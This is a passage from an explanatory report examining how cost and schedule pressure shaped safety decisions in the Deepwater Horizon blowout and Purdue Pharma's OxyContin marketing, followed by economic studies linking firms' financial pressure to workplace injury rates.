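Jesse Gagliano, Halliburton's cementing engineer, warned BP that using too few centralizers could leave channels in the cement. Brian Morel, the BP engineer who wrote much of the plan, answered that it was "too late" to get more to the rig. But fifteen more arrived on April 16. Guide objected that they might catch on the way down and that "it will take ten hrs to install them." The crew left them out. According to Transocean's spokesman, the crew used less than a third of the recommended number.

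Ten hours cost about $222,000 at the rig's daily rate. Guide's email is the clearest written sign that time influenced a safety decision at Macondo, but he also had a technical objection. He later told Bartlit's team that a delay would have carried risks because the hole was still open. The team accepted that there was some risk but noted that nobody at BP had systematically compared it with the benefit of more centralizers.

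BP's investigators concluded that the team had wrongly judged the extra centralizers unsuitable, according to Morningstar's *Our Analysis of BP's Bly Report*. They also concluded that more centralizers would not have changed the outcome. BP had an interest in that conclusion, but it may be right, since the cement had several other weaknesses.

### The cement and its tests

Halliburton's laboratory had found in February that the foamed cement planned for Macondo was unstable, meaning the bubbles might not stay evenly spread. BP had these results, but apparently nobody there examined them properly or showed them to the company's cement expert.

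BP's engineers distrusted Gagliano's work so much that BP had asked Halliburton to replace him. Three days before the blowout, Morel complained that he had requested the latest laboratory tests "multiple times" and that Gagliano had again left them to the last minute. Halliburton pumped the cement without giving BP any stability results from April.

The safer course was to wait for a good test result or change the cement recipe, and either would have kept the rig idle. Halliburton replied that it had worked under BP's direction and that BP had constrained the design, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Panel* reported. That is a poor excuse for withholding test results. But nobody knows exactly why the cement failed, and a joint federal investigation that reported in September 2011 could not pinpoint the cause, according to Offshore Engineer's *Macondo report slams BP, contractors*.

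BP had a team from the oil-services company Schlumberger ready to run a cement evaluation log, in which a tool lowered into the well checks the cement behind the casing. BP sent the team home because no fluid had drained into the rock while Halliburton was pumping the cement. This was good evidence that the rock had not cracked, but almost no evidence about whether the cement had sealed the well.

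Skipping the log saved rig time. Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout* reports that members of one investigation thought such logs were of limited use in a well like Macondo but believed BP should have run one anyway. That seems right because, although a log could have missed the leak, BP had more reason than usual to doubt this cement. BP later admitted that its own standards had required a formal risk assessment, which might have led the team to run the log.

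### A plan that kept changing

On April 12, a well site leader told Morel that the rig was "in the dark" about the steps for closing the well. Morel's first draft of those steps that day contained no negative pressure test. He added the test after another well site leader asked for it. The order of the steps changed repeatedly over the next week.

BP had also reorganized its Gulf staff that month, so engineers and operations managers no longer reported to the same person. On April 17, Guide wrote to his boss, David Sims, that the well site leaders had spoken of "flying by the seat of our pants," and asked, "What is my authority?" Sims answered that he had to go to dance practice and that they should stay positive until the well was finished. Bartlit's team saw no reason BP could not have stopped for a day, which would have cost it about half a million dollars.

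The final plan reached the rig on the morning of April 20. The crew would replace the mud with seawater down to 8,367 feet and only then set a second cement plug near that depth. Until that plug was in place, the cement at the bottom would be the only barrier inside the well besides the blowout preventer, which someone would have to close.

The crew could have set the plug first, while the heavy mud was still in the well, or installed extra mechanical plugs. They could also have put the plug higher, at about 6,000 feet, as in Morel's first draft. Replacing the mud only to that depth would have removed about 1,700 psi of pressure instead of 2,350. BP had a technical reason for wanting the plug deeper, which was to protect the place where it would later fit a lockdown sleeve, a device that holds the casing down at the sea floor. Bartlit's team could not tell whether the deep plug or the order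 of the steps saved any time.

### The negative pressure test

On the afternoon and evening of April 20, the crew ran the test several times but could not get rid of the pressure in the drill pipe, which returned to about 1,400 psi. They should have concluded from this that oil or gas was entering the well. Jason Anderson, an experienced Transocean supervisor, reportedly attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect," in which heavy fluid above a rubber seal pressed on the fluid below. BP's two well site leaders accepted this explanation and declared the test a success.

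Everyone who later testified or spoke to Bartlit's team about the bladder effect agreed that it does not exist. When one of the well site leaders described the theory in an email after the blowout, Pat O'Bryan, BP's vice president for drilling in the Gulf, replied with several lines of question marks. O'Bryan had been on the rig during the test, partly to recognize the rig's high performance, but nobody consulted him.

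The fluid in the well may have added to the confusion over the test. BP had chosen to use leftover material, originally mixed to plug cracks in the rock, as a spacer between the mud and the seawater, which meant it did not have to dispose of the material. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* considers whether some of this spacer moved into the kill line, a side pipe that the crew used in the test.

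Accepting the bladder effect as the explanation for the strange readings saved the time an investigation would have taken. But the crew had already repeated the test, which they probably would not have done if their only aim had been to finish quickly. Neither BP nor Transocean had trained them to run or interpret the test, and BP did not require them to call shore about an odd result. Ignorance explains this mistake better than haste does, although BP would have had to spend time and money on training to prevent it.

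### The last hour

After the test, the crew kept replacing mud with seawater. A basic way to spot a kick, an unplanned flow of oil or gas into the well, is to compare the fluid going in with the fluid coming out. But the crew routed returning fluid around the tanks they used to measure it, and did other jobs at the same time. The National Academies' committee found that oil and gas had been flowing for more than 50 minutes before anyone noticed.

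Transocean had received a warning of this danger four months earlier, when a barrier that had passed its test failed on one of its North Sea rigs while the crew was replacing mud with seawater. The crew closed the well in time, but the incident led to 11 days of extra work and cost the company more than £5 million. Transocean wrote up the lessons, but it sent the main advisory only to staff in the North Sea, and there is no sign that anyone on the Deepwater Horizon saw it.

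At about 9:40 p.m., mud spilled onto the rig floor. The crew closed parts of the blowout preventer, but gas was already above it, and the rig exploded about nine minutes later. The blind shear ram then failed to seal the well. Some parts of the preventer had gone nearly ten years without a certification that federal rules required every three to five years, and the rig had not been in dry dock since it was built in 2001. BP and Transocean disagreed about whether money was the reason for this. Bartlit's team did not conclude that poor maintenance caused the failure.

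### What the decisions saved

Bartlit's team listed nine decisions that increased the risk of a blowout. They thought a safer alternative was available in every case, and they concluded that the riskier choice saved time in seven of them.

| Decision | Did it save time? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for more centralizers | Yes | BP, onshore |
| Not waiting for cement stability results or changing the recipe | Yes | Halliburton and perhaps BP, onshore |
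| Not running a cement evaluation log | Yes | BP, onshore |
| Using leftover material as a spacer | Yes | BP, onshore |
| Replacing mud with seawater before setting the second plug | Unclear | BP, onshore |
| Setting that plug 3,000 feet below the sea floor | Unclear | BP, onshore, with federal approval |
| Not installing extra barriers | Yes | BP, onshore |
| Not investigating the negative pressure test further | Yes | BP and perhaps Transocean, on the rig |
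| Bypassing the measuring tanks and doing other jobs during displacement | Yes | Transocean and perhaps BP, on the rig |

The commission declined to say whether saving time was the motive. It concluded in its final report that many of the risky decisions, "whether purposeful or not," had "clearly saved those companies significant time (and money)" (quoted in Legal Planet's *Plenty of Blame to Go Around*, 2011). It added that there is nothing inherently wrong with choosing the cheaper or faster option. Bartlit's team went slightly further and called it "a reasonable inference" that the overruns had affected decisions, consciously or unconsciously.

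The seven time-saving decisions out of nine are weaker evidence than they look, because the list contains only decisions that added risk. When an hour costs $22,000, the quicker option will often be tempting for good reasons as well as bad ones. Showing that BP systematically chose speed over safety would also require knowing how often the team took the slower, safer option, as it did when it repeated the negative pressure test. The two decisions whose savings are unclear, the deep plug and the early removal of the mud, were also among the most dangerous.

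The case that money mattered rests more on what BP failed to do. BP required outside reviewers to check a well's design before drilling, but not the changes its team made afterward, when the team made almost all the risky decisions. A 2008 internal review, three years after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, had warned that staff did not fully understand the major hazards of process safety. BP was improving its risk assessments, but the new procedures were not in place for Macondo. The team could see that installing the centralizers would take ten hours, but without those procedures nobody had to work out how much each shortcut reduced safety, or how much the shortcuts reduced it together.

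The blowout resembles Rasmussen's ferry case more than an amoral calculation. Engineers on shore weakened the cement, while the crew treated it as a reliable barrier and paid less attention to the well. Even Gagliano, who had warned about the centralizers, said he "did not think there would be a well control issue." Saving time and money probably contributed to the blowout, but mainly because the companies had no effective check on how the savings affected safety. There is little evidence that anyone knowingly accepted a serious chance of disaster to finish sooner.

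### How the other inquiries compare

A National Academies committee of 15 experts reached a similar view but did not settle the question of motive. It found that the crew went ahead even though repeated tests had failed to show that the cement was sound. It called this one of several questionable decisions that "evidenced a lack of safety-driven decision making." It also concluded that BP could have closed the well safely with other available techniques, which makes it hard to blame the blowout on the difficult rock.

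The committee added that a well's overall safety is hard for anyone to judge because the industry divides the work among many contractors, each of which understands only part of the well. BP was best placed to see the whole, and the committee thought operators like BP should have ultimate responsibility for the well's safety.

BP's investigators had published their own report in September 2010, organized around the barriers that failed, such as the cement and the crew's monitoring of the well. Bartlit's team, which used BP's findings, traced the same failures to management. Transocean called BP's report "self-serving" and blamed BP's design of the well, but Transocean's crew had helped misread the test and had missed the kick. Each company had reason to emphasize the others' mistakes, so the two independent inquiries deserve more weight.

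### Why the regulator did not stop the work

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, was supposed to police offshore drilling and also collected the government's income from it. Interior Secretary James Watt had combined the two jobs in one agency in 1982. The managers responsible for each job reported to the same director, according to a case study by the University of Vermont (2021). Bob Graham, the commission's co-chair, said in ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* that this arrangement had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety as a priority in the department."

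The agency was also short of expertise. Between 1985 and 2009, the number of producing wells in Gulf waters deeper than 1,000 feet rose from 65 to 602, while MMS struggled to recruit engineers and inspectors. Its New Orleans office had one drilling engineer to review several hundred permits a year. On April 16, BP asked to set its plug 2,000 feet deeper than the rules allowed, and MMS agreed in less than 90 minutes. BP's reason for the request involved a lockdown sleeve, and the official who approved it admitted that he had no training in those devices. MMS also approved three applications in which BP mistakenly gave the amount of cement as 26 barrels instead of 60.

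The rules left out most of what went wrong, so better staffing would not have solved everything. MMS did not require a negative pressure test on any well or specify what counted as passing one. On April 17, Morel asked colleagues whether there were any requirements for the test because he couldn't "find any specifics." MMS also did not require companies to test their cement recipes or use centralizers. Some of its officials noticed risks in Macondo's design but kept quiet. They saw their job as checking compliance, and one feared being held responsible if his advice went wrong.

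The evidence for regulatory capture is mixed. The agency's dependence on oil revenue may well explain why its rules lagged so far behind the industry. But Bartlit's team found no evidence that ethical lapses at MMS contributed to the blowout, and in March the agency had refused BP's request to delay a test of the blowout preventer. MMS had much of the relevant information but lacked the rules and expertise to act on it. BP had told the agency where the plug would go and that it would run a negative pressure test, whereas Boeing had kept the FAA from understanding MCAS.

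Bartlit's team thought that simply putting more inspectors on the rig would not have prevented the blowout. The National Academies' committee recommended that regulators identify critical points at which a crew must get approval before continuing. If there had been such a point before the crew replaced the mud, someone off the rig would have had to look at the 1,400 psi reading.

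## How did sales targets override safety in the marketing of OxyContin?

Safety is largely a matter of engineering on an aircraft or an oil rig, but it depends more on information with a prescription painkiller. Purdue Pharma had to give doctors accurate warnings about OxyContin, promote the drug truthfully and watch for diversion, in which legally made drugs reach addicts and dealers. Doing any of this well could reduce Purdue's sales, and by 2001 OxyContin made up 90 percent of its prescription sales.

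OxyContin contains oxycodone, an opioid about twice as potent as morphine. The tablets release it slowly, so each can hold more oxycodone than an ordinary painkiller and patients take them only twice a day. But people who crushed a tablet and snorted it, or dissolved and injected it, got the whole dose at once.

Much of the evidence about the early marketing comes from *Prescription Drugs* (2003), a report by GAO, the agency that audits the US government for Congress. Purdue supplied many of the figures and told GAO the report seemed fair and balanced, so the numbers are probably not slanted against the company.

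### The 1995 label

When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved OxyContin in 1995, it let Purdue say on the label that the slow release was believed to reduce abuse. FDA officials later told GAO that abusers usually want a fast, intense effect, which a slow-release tablet would not give them. The officials had not recognized that people could get this effect by dissolving and injecting the tablets.

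The mistake is hard to excuse completely, because the same label warned patients that breaking, chewing or crushing the tablets could lead them to absorb a toxic dose. The FDA therefore knew how to defeat the slow release but did not expect many people to do it on purpose. GAO thought the warning might have taught abusers the method, although such warnings were customary for slow-release drugs of this kind.

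The label also compared OxyContin's abuse potential with morphine's and described addiction as rare when doctors used opioids properly. A salesperson could therefore reassure doctors by quoting selectively from an official document.

Curtis Wright, the FDA medical officer who led the OxyContin review, later left the agency for a job at Purdue. His move has become a standard example of regulatory capture. It is reasonable to ask whether he was thinking about future employers during the review, but taking the job doesn't prove that he had favored Purdue. In 2003, FDA officials called the label's wording "unfortunate" but said it had reflected what was known at the time.

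In July 2001, after reports of addiction, overdoses and deaths, the FDA removed the claim about slow release. It added a boxed warning, the strongest kind it can require, and put the comparison with morphine inside the box. It also required Purdue to state that nobody had the data to show how often chronic pain patients became addicted. Sales of OxyContin under the old label had reached nearly $2 billion by the end of 2000.

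The FDA also changed which patients the label recommended the drug for. The 1995 label had recommended it for pain lasting "more than a few days," while the new one recommended it for patients who needed continuous treatment "for an extended period of time." This ruled out many short-term uses, but it also presented long-term use as normal, even though the FDA had just conceded that the risk of addiction was unknown.

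### How Purdue rewarded sales

Purdue told its sales staff to concentrate on doctors who already prescribed a lot of opioids. Each representative kept a list of 105 to 140 doctors and typically visited each one every three or four weeks. Purdue also looked for family doctors who might start prescribing OxyContin. By 2003, nearly half of the drug's prescribers were family doctors or other primary care physicians. The US Drug Enforcement Administration worried that many of these doctors knew too little about treating pain.

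| | 1996 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| OxyContin sales | $45 million | $1.35 billion |
| Prescriptions | 317,000 | 7.2 million |
| Purdue sales positions | 318 | 766 |
| Estimated bonuses tied to OxyContin | $1 million | $40 million |

In 2001, the average representative earned a $55,000 salary and a $71,500 bonus, so more than half of their pay depended on sales. The highest bonus was nearly $240,000. Purdue based the bonuses on sales quotas for each territory and raised the quotas as OxyContin sales grew, so representatives had to sell more each year to earn the same amount.

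The bonuses also gave representatives a reason to ignore diversion, because one whose best customer was a doctor selling prescriptions to addicts would earn more by keeping quiet. In 2001, a federal prosecutor pointed out to Purdue that a bonus could depend on one doctor's prescriptions, and the company then limited how much a representative could earn from growth in a single doctor's prescriptions.

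Purdue already had the information it needed to look for such doctors. It bought data on how many opioid prescriptions each doctor wrote, and sent its sales representatives daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on these prescriptions. But it did not tell them to look for signs of diversion, such as many patients paying in cash, until the fall of 2002. Within a year, Purdue had referred 39 doctors and other health professionals to the authorities, mostly because of reports from its sales force. The representatives could evidently recognize suspicious doctors, and Purdue could have asked them to do so years earlier.

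### Promotion that the FDA did not check

Purdue urged doctors to make OxyContin the opioid "to start with and to stay with." In 1998, it began sending out 15,000 copies of a video in which a doctor claimed that opioids caused addiction in less than 1 percent of patients. The FDA told GAO that this figure had not been substantiated. Purdue was supposed to submit the video to the FDA when it first used it but did not, and later called this an oversight.

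Submitting every video to the FDA might have made little difference, because the agency did not review the ones Purdue did submit until GAO asked about them. Companies sent the FDA about 34,000 pieces of promotional material in 2001, and it had 39 positions for overseeing all drug advertising, or about 870 pieces per position. The law also allowed companies to use most promotional material before the FDA had seen it. As with MCAS at Boeing, the regulator lacked both the staff and the information to oversee Purdue's marketing.

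Marketing was probably not the only reason OxyContin sales grew so quickly. The World Health Organization and others had argued since 1986 that doctors undertreated pain, and American medical bodies were urging doctors to take it more seriously. Doctors were also prescribing other opioids more often for pain unrelated to cancer. Between 1997 and 2002, the share of prescriptions written for such pain rose from 46 to 72 percent for Duragesic, a rival company's fentanyl patch, and from 73 to 85 percent for OxyContin. But in OxyContin's first six years, Purdue spent six to twelve times as much promoting it as it had spent on its older morphine tablet, or as Duragesic's maker had spent on the patch, so Purdue presumably expected promotion to increase sales.

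### What Purdue admitted in 2007

In May 2007, Purdue Pharma's affiliate, the Purdue Frederick Company, pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin, which means selling it with false or misleading labeling. The company admitted that from 1996 to 2001 it had falsely marketed the drug as less addictive, less open to abuse and less likely to cause dependence and withdrawal than other pain medicines. Prosecutors said it had done so despite warnings from doctors, the media and its own sales force, according to KFF Health News' *Purdue Pharma, Executives Plead Guilty to Misbranding OxyContin, Fined $634.5M*.

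GAO pointed out in 2003 that Purdue relied on the FDA-approved label when it marketed OxyContin as having a low potential for abuse. This is a partial defense at best. The label gave Purdue some support for claiming that the slow release reduced abuse, but it does not explain why Purdue's staff told doctors that patients were less likely to suffer withdrawal.

Purdue's president, chief legal officer and former chief medical officer also pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia's *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (2007). Their offenses were misdemeanors, for which the law can hold senior managers responsible without proof that they knew about the violation. As Quimbee's *United States v. Purdue Frederick Co., Inc* explains, the pleas did not imply that any of the three knew about the false claims. The company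 agreed that certain employees had made the claims with the intent to defraud or mislead, but the case did not establish how far up the company the fraud went.

### Why sales fell when the tablets became harder to crush

In 2007, Purdue signed a five-year agreement with the US health department's inspector general that restricted its marketing. It also ran a program to detect diversion, in which sales representatives reported doctors who worried them. Purdue's lawyers could place a doctor on a list called Region Zero, and representatives then had to stop visiting that doctor.

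In August 2010, Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush or dissolve, and sales began to fall at once. Purdue's own study, which covered August 2009 to July 2011, found that doctors in Region Zero wrote 86 percent fewer OxyContin prescriptions after the switch. A later company document attributed about 40 percent of the total decline in 2010 and 2011 to these doctors. The study also found that prescriptions fell most for the strongest tablets and for patients who paid in cash.

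These findings appear in the Justice Department's *Agreed Statement of Facts*, which the consulting firm McKinsey accepted in December 2024 to settle an investigation into its work for Purdue. Purdue was not a party to the statement, so it could not dispute which evidence was included. But McKinsey had strong reason to object to anything untrue, and much of the statement consists of emails and slides from the time.

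Some of the fall in sales had more innocent causes, such as stricter pharmacy rules. The study should still have alarmed Purdue, because people who take a tablet as prescribed have little reason to care whether they can crush it. Prescriptions also fell steeply among heavy prescribers whom Purdue's representatives were still visiting, which suggests that the company's list had missed many suspicious doctors.

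McKinsey had been helping Purdue map where people abused OxyContin. Purdue ended that project in March 2012, partly because of trouble obtaining data on individual doctors. The next month, a member of the Sackler family, which owned Purdue, wrote to an executive about the fall in sales and asked, "What are we doing to identify corrective actions?"

### The plan to "turbocharge" sales

McKinsey sent Purdue a proposal four days later. A revised version listed the upcoming end of the agreement with the inspector general as a possible source of new options, but later versions left this out. The agreement expired in January 2013, and Purdue hired McKinsey that May to find ways to raise OxyContin revenue quickly.

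McKinsey advised Purdue to direct its sales force at "High Value Prescribers," the doctors most likely to write many more prescriptions after a visit. It suggested choosing them based on their specialty, how much OxyContin they already prescribed, and how readily they changed brands or used generic drugs. Some were writing 25 times as many OxyContin prescriptions as similar doctors. McKinsey also wanted representatives to have less freedom in choosing whom to visit, and it estimated that its advice on sales calls could bring in $220 million.

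McKinsey identified the doctors from the same commercial data it had used two years earlier to study abuse. A very high number of prescriptions could mean either a busy pain specialist or a "pill mill," a practice that sells prescriptions. McKinsey had treated unusually high prescribing as a reason to look closer in the abuse study, but the sales plan used it as a reason to visit the doctors more often.

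McKinsey's consultants knew that OxyContin was being abused. One of them accompanied a sales representative to a pharmacist who was shaking and had a gun, and noted that "abuse is definitely a huge issue." A large pharmacy chain had introduced warning flags for suspicious prescriptions and, under a settlement with the DEA, had stopped counting controlled drugs toward its pharmacists' bonuses. McKinsey told Purdue that this chain accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the fall in OxyContin sales that spring. It proposed that Purdue's leaders speak to the chain and explore mailing the drug directly to patients. McKinsey described this as helping patients who could not fill legitimate prescriptions, and there probably were some, but the proposals would also have weakened the pharmacies' checks.

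Members of the Sackler family, which owned Purdue, heard McKinsey's plan on August 23, 2013. A McKinsey partner wrote afterward that they had given "a ringing endorsement of 'moving forward fast.'" But the night before, Purdue's vice president of sales and marketing, Russell Gasdia, had told McKinsey that he had real concerns "on the need to turbocharge sales," according to the Deccan Herald. He may have feared more abuse, or he may have agreed with another Purdue executive, who had told McKinsey that the market was saturated and that OxyContin was in natural decline.

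Purdue introduced the plan to its sales force in January 2014. In the first quarter, 72 percent of representatives earned an OxyContin bonus of at least $5,000, and the company attributed this partly to better targeting.

### Visits to doctors whom Purdue suspected

Purdue had said it would remove Region Zero doctors from its new lists of sales targets, but in January 2014 a McKinsey consultant reported that some were still there. In February, a sales manager in South Florida complained that 10 to 15 percent of her team's targets were unsuitable, including doctors her staff had already reported to the diversion program. Purdue's managers replied that reported doctors stayed on the list unless the lawyers decided to remove them.

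A sales representative's suspicion was enough to start an inquiry but not to stop sales visits to the doctor. This had some justification, because a mistaken report could deprive an honest doctor's patients of treatment. But Purdue could have suspended visits during an inquiry with little harm to anyone but itself.

The ten prescribers at one clinic wrote nearly 12,000 OxyContin prescriptions in the period McKinsey studied, more than twice as many as the 1,261 prescribers at a university teaching hospital. Purdue did not place the clinic's owner in Region Zero until November 2014, despite several earlier reports. Its representatives kept visiting his colleagues, at least 1,500 times after October 2014. Prosecutors charged the owner in April 2016. That June, McKinsey listed his clinic among the highest-volume accounts in a presentation to Purdue and recommended more visits to such accounts.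 McKinsey may not have known about the reports or the charges. The owner pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 70 months in prison.

### McKinsey's work for the FDA

McKinsey also worked for the FDA while it advised Purdue. From 2014 to 2017, the FDA paid it about $5.1 million to assess Sentinel, a system the agency uses to monitor the safety of drugs already on the market. McKinsey had told the FDA that consultants who served the agency would not work on competitively sensitive projects for a significant period afterward, typically two years.

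In December 2015, a consultant who had helped lead the Sentinel project met Purdue's head of research to discuss a possible new drug, which Sentinel would have monitored. In May 2016, the consultant's colleagues suggested offering Purdue their expertise from Sentinel because it would be "v[ery] useful for them in opioids." In January 2018, a leader of the Sentinel project spent more than a day at Purdue's headquarters advising on how to cut costs in areas including regulatory compliance.

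McKinsey admitted that it had not told the FDA about this work but denied that the projects were competitively sensitive. The Justice Department alleged that they were, and McKinsey settled the claim without a trial. The statement of facts contains no sign that the overlap changed any FDA decision, and the FDA projects concerned the agency's processes and technology, not particular drugs. The greater harm may have been to the FDA's ability to judge the advice it was paying for.

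The rules that the FDA adopted for opioids in 2012 are better evidence of industry influence. In October 2008, the FDA asked Purdue for a plan to control OxyContin's risks, and Purdue's consultants at McKinsey drafted one that required training and certification for prescribers and a database of patients. That December, the FDA told Purdue not to submit it, because the agency was considering a common plan for all such drugs. Twenty-five drug companies then wrote that plan together. The version the FDA approved made training voluntary and left out the certification and database that McKinsey had proposed.

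### What Purdue admitted in 2020

In November 2020, Purdue pleaded guilty to defrauding the federal government and paying illegal kickbacks. It admitted that from 2007 to 2017 it told the DEA it had an effective program against diversion, while it continued to market opioids to more than 100 doctors and other providers it had good reason to suspect of diversion. It also gave the DEA misleading information to support requests for larger manufacturing quotas.

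Purdue paid kickbacks to doctors, as fees for giving talks, and to Practice Fusion, which made medical records software. It paid Practice Fusion to build alerts into the software that would influence doctors to prescribe more of Purdue's opioids. To doctors, the alerts would look like neutral medical guidance.

Much of this happened under the 2007 agreement, whose purpose was to prevent a repeat.

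### Did the marketing cause deaths?

In 2003, GAO tried to compare OxyContin's availability in different places with its abuse there, but gave up because the data were too poor. The DEA's databases generally did not record brand names, and some did not cover the rural areas where the abuse had started.

*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2022) compares five states with the rest of the country before and after OxyContin went on sale in 1996. At the time, these states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) required doctors to prescribe such drugs on triplicate forms, with one copy for the state. Doctors disliked the forms, and documents from lawsuits against Purdue suggest that it marketed OxyContin less in these states as a result.

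In the years after the launch, OxyContin distribution was more than 50 percent lower in the triplicate states than in the others. Before 1996, the triplicate states had higher rates of overdose deaths, but their rates then grew much more slowly and were soon lower than those of the other states. The difference was still visible twenty years later. Long-standing differences between the states can't easily explain a reversal that followed the launch so closely.

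However, five states are a small group, and something else about them may have slowed the growth in deaths. The forms also made OxyContin harder to prescribe, and Purdue marketed it less where it expected to sell less, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of marketing from that of availability.

Hadland, Rivera-Aguirre and colleagues (2019) studied marketing more directly in *Association of Pharmaceutical Industry Marketing of Opioid Products With Mortality From Opioid-Related Overdoses*. They compared the $39.7 million that opioid makers paid to 67,507 doctors between August 2013 and December 2015 with overdose deaths in each US county a year later. Where the number of payments per resident was one standard deviation higher, the death rate from prescription opioids was 18 percent higher. Where the dollar value of payments per resident was one standard deviation higher, the death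 rate was 9 percent higher. This suggests that frequent small payments, such as meals, may matter more than a few large ones.

This study is weaker evidence that marketing caused deaths. Companies sent representatives to places where doctors already prescribed heavily, as McKinsey's plan for Purdue shows, and those places would probably have had more deaths anyway. The study also covered all opioid makers, during a period when OxyContin's sales were falling.

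Not all of the more than 450,000 deaths in the opioid crisis between 1999 and 2020 can be attributed to OxyContin, because most opioid deaths in recent years have involved drugs that Purdue never sold. Heroin deaths rose sharply after 2010, and illegally made fentanyl began to spread around 2013. By 2017, fentanyl and similar synthetic opioids were involved in about 60 percent of opioid deaths.

But the later deaths are still partly linked to OxyContin. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) found that after the 2010 change to the tablets, heroin deaths rose more in states where more people had misused OxyContin before the change. Some users seem to have switched to heroin when they could no longer crush the tablets. By then, making OxyContin safer could not undo the harm to people already addicted, and it may have made things worse for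 some of them.

### Drift or deliberate wrongdoing?

In the early years, the company drifted into some of its unsafe marketing. The FDA had accepted the theory that slow release would reduce abuse, and respected medical bodies wanted doctors to treat pain more actively. A sales representative who repeated that fewer than 1 percent of patients became addicted may well have believed it. Higher quotas each year would then have pushed staff to sell a little more aggressively, without anyone deciding to sell to addicts.

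Drift cannot fully explain even those years, because Purdue agreed in its first guilty plea that some employees had intended to deceive. A prosecutor told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2007 that the purpose had been to mislead doctors and consumers, and FDA investigators uncovered what the agency called an "extensive, long-term scheme."

Drift is a much less plausible explanation for Purdue's conduct after 2007. The company knew about the danger from its prosecution, and its own staff had warned it about particular doctors. It learned from its study of the new tablets that much of its lost revenue had probably come from abuse, and it then paid McKinsey to help win revenue back. Its false assurances to the DEA also suggest that it acted deliberately.

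No known document shows a Purdue manager accepting a number of deaths in return for sales. The closest is a 2017 McKinsey presentation that proposed paying insurers a rebate, perhaps $7,000, for each customer who overdosed on OxyContin or became addicted to it. McKinsey estimated that the rebates could cost Purdue between $53 million and $123 million. The proposal attached a dollar amount to the harm, but it was meant to persuade insurers to keep covering the drug, and Purdue did not adopt it. A McKinsey partner deleted his Purdue files in 2018, which shows that he feared an investigation but not what he had believed in 2013.

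How much Purdue's leaders knew is also disputed. The Sacklers have said that the family members on Purdue's board acted ethically and lawfully. The bonuses and target lists made it easier for them not to know, because they received reports on sales while the reports about individual doctors went to the lawyers. But they knew about the 2007 conviction when they approved the plan to raise sales, and one of them had asked for "corrective actions" when sales fell.

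In 2017, Purdue's chief executive, Craig Landau, wrote that the opioid crisis came from doctors without the right training writing too many prescriptions, at too high a dose and for too long. When Purdue dismantled its sales campaign, he reportedly said that it was something "we should have done five years ago," a time when Purdue was looking for ways to increase sales.

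## Do firms under financial pressure have worse safety records on average?

The cases of Boeing, BP and Purdue are weak evidence about firms in general, because investigators studied them only after people had died. Other firms face similar pressure every year without a disaster, and nobody investigates them as closely. Airbus competed for the same orders as Boeing and also put new engines on an existing airliner, but its aircraft did not have a similar pair of crashes.

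Studying only firms that had accidents creates what researchers call a selection problem. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 firms are under heavy financial pressure and that ten of the 1,000 have a disaster. If pressure makes no difference, about nine of the ten disasters will happen at firms under pressure, because most firms are. Investigators would find tight budgets and late projects in nearly every case, and might wrongly conclude that these had caused the accidents. To find out whether pressure matters, they would need to compare the accident rate at firms under pressure with the rate at other firms.

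Economists have compared the safety records of firms under more and less financial pressure, using data on workplace injuries, airline accidents and product recalls. In most of these comparisons, the firms under more pressure have somewhat worse records, often by 5 to 15 percent.

### Why a simple comparison is not enough

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) describes the ideal experiment, in which a researcher would give extra money to one of two identical firms, chosen at random, and see whether its injury rate fell relative to the other's. In practice, researchers have to compare firms that differ in many ways besides money.

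Several of these differences could make poorer firms look more dangerous even if a lack of money did no harm. Heavy machinery injures people, and it is also good collateral, so firms that use it may borrow more. Bad managers may lose money and neglect safety. A fast-growing firm has many inexperienced workers and little spare cash. Injuries are also expensive, so they may cause the financial pressure. However, some argue that debt makes a firm safer by forcing managers to run it efficiently.

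Cohn and Wardlaw matched US Bureau of Labor Statistics injury records from 2002 to 2009 to the accounts of 2,251 firms. They compared each workplace with itself in other years, so permanent differences between workplaces can't explain the results. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation, equal to about 22 percent of its assets, its injury rate was 5.6 percent higher the following year, and the rate of injuries that kept somebody off work was 6.5 percent higher. A workplace's injury rate was not related to its firm's debt in later years, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt.

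The same comparison found no link between injuries and a firm's cash flow or cash holdings, which does not fit well with the theory that a firm's finances affect its safety. Cohn and Wardlaw accept that these results are not strong evidence of cause and effect.

### A tax holiday as an experiment

They therefore looked for events that suddenly changed how much money some firms had, for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004, Congress allowed US companies to bring foreign profits home once at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. Companies brought back $312 billion. Only firms with foreign profits gained extra money to spend in the United States from this change.

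Cohn and Wardlaw paired each workplace whose owner had foreign profits with a similar workplace whose owner had none. They then estimated the effect of the money on injury rates, in essence, as

(exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before).

Subtracting the second bracket removes any change that affected both groups, such as a general improvement in safety. The method works only if the two groups' injury rates would otherwise have changed in the same way. This seems plausible because the rates moved almost identically before 2004.

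Injuries at the exposed workplaces fell by 0.0006 per 1,000 hours worked relative to the others, or about 2.4 percent of the average rate of 0.0247. A plant with 1,000 workers would typically have had about 41 injuries a year, and the extra money would have prevented one.

Cohn and Wardlaw report a larger figure, 8.7 percent, because they estimate the effect of a full standard deviation increase in a firm's cash flow. The foreign profits were worth only about 28 percent of that increase, so they divided 0.0006 by 0.278. This assumes the effect grows in proportion to cash flow and firms could spend all their foreign profits at home.

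They ran similar tests on two other events. The first was the credit crisis of 2007 and 2008, when some firms had large debts falling due and could not easily borrow again. The second was a change in the price of oil, which raised or lowered oil companies' income and so affected what they could spend at their non-oil workplaces.

| Event | Firms affected | Estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow | Main weakness |
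|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | Firms with foreign profits | 8.7 percent fewer injuries after a gain | Nobody observed how much money each firm gained |
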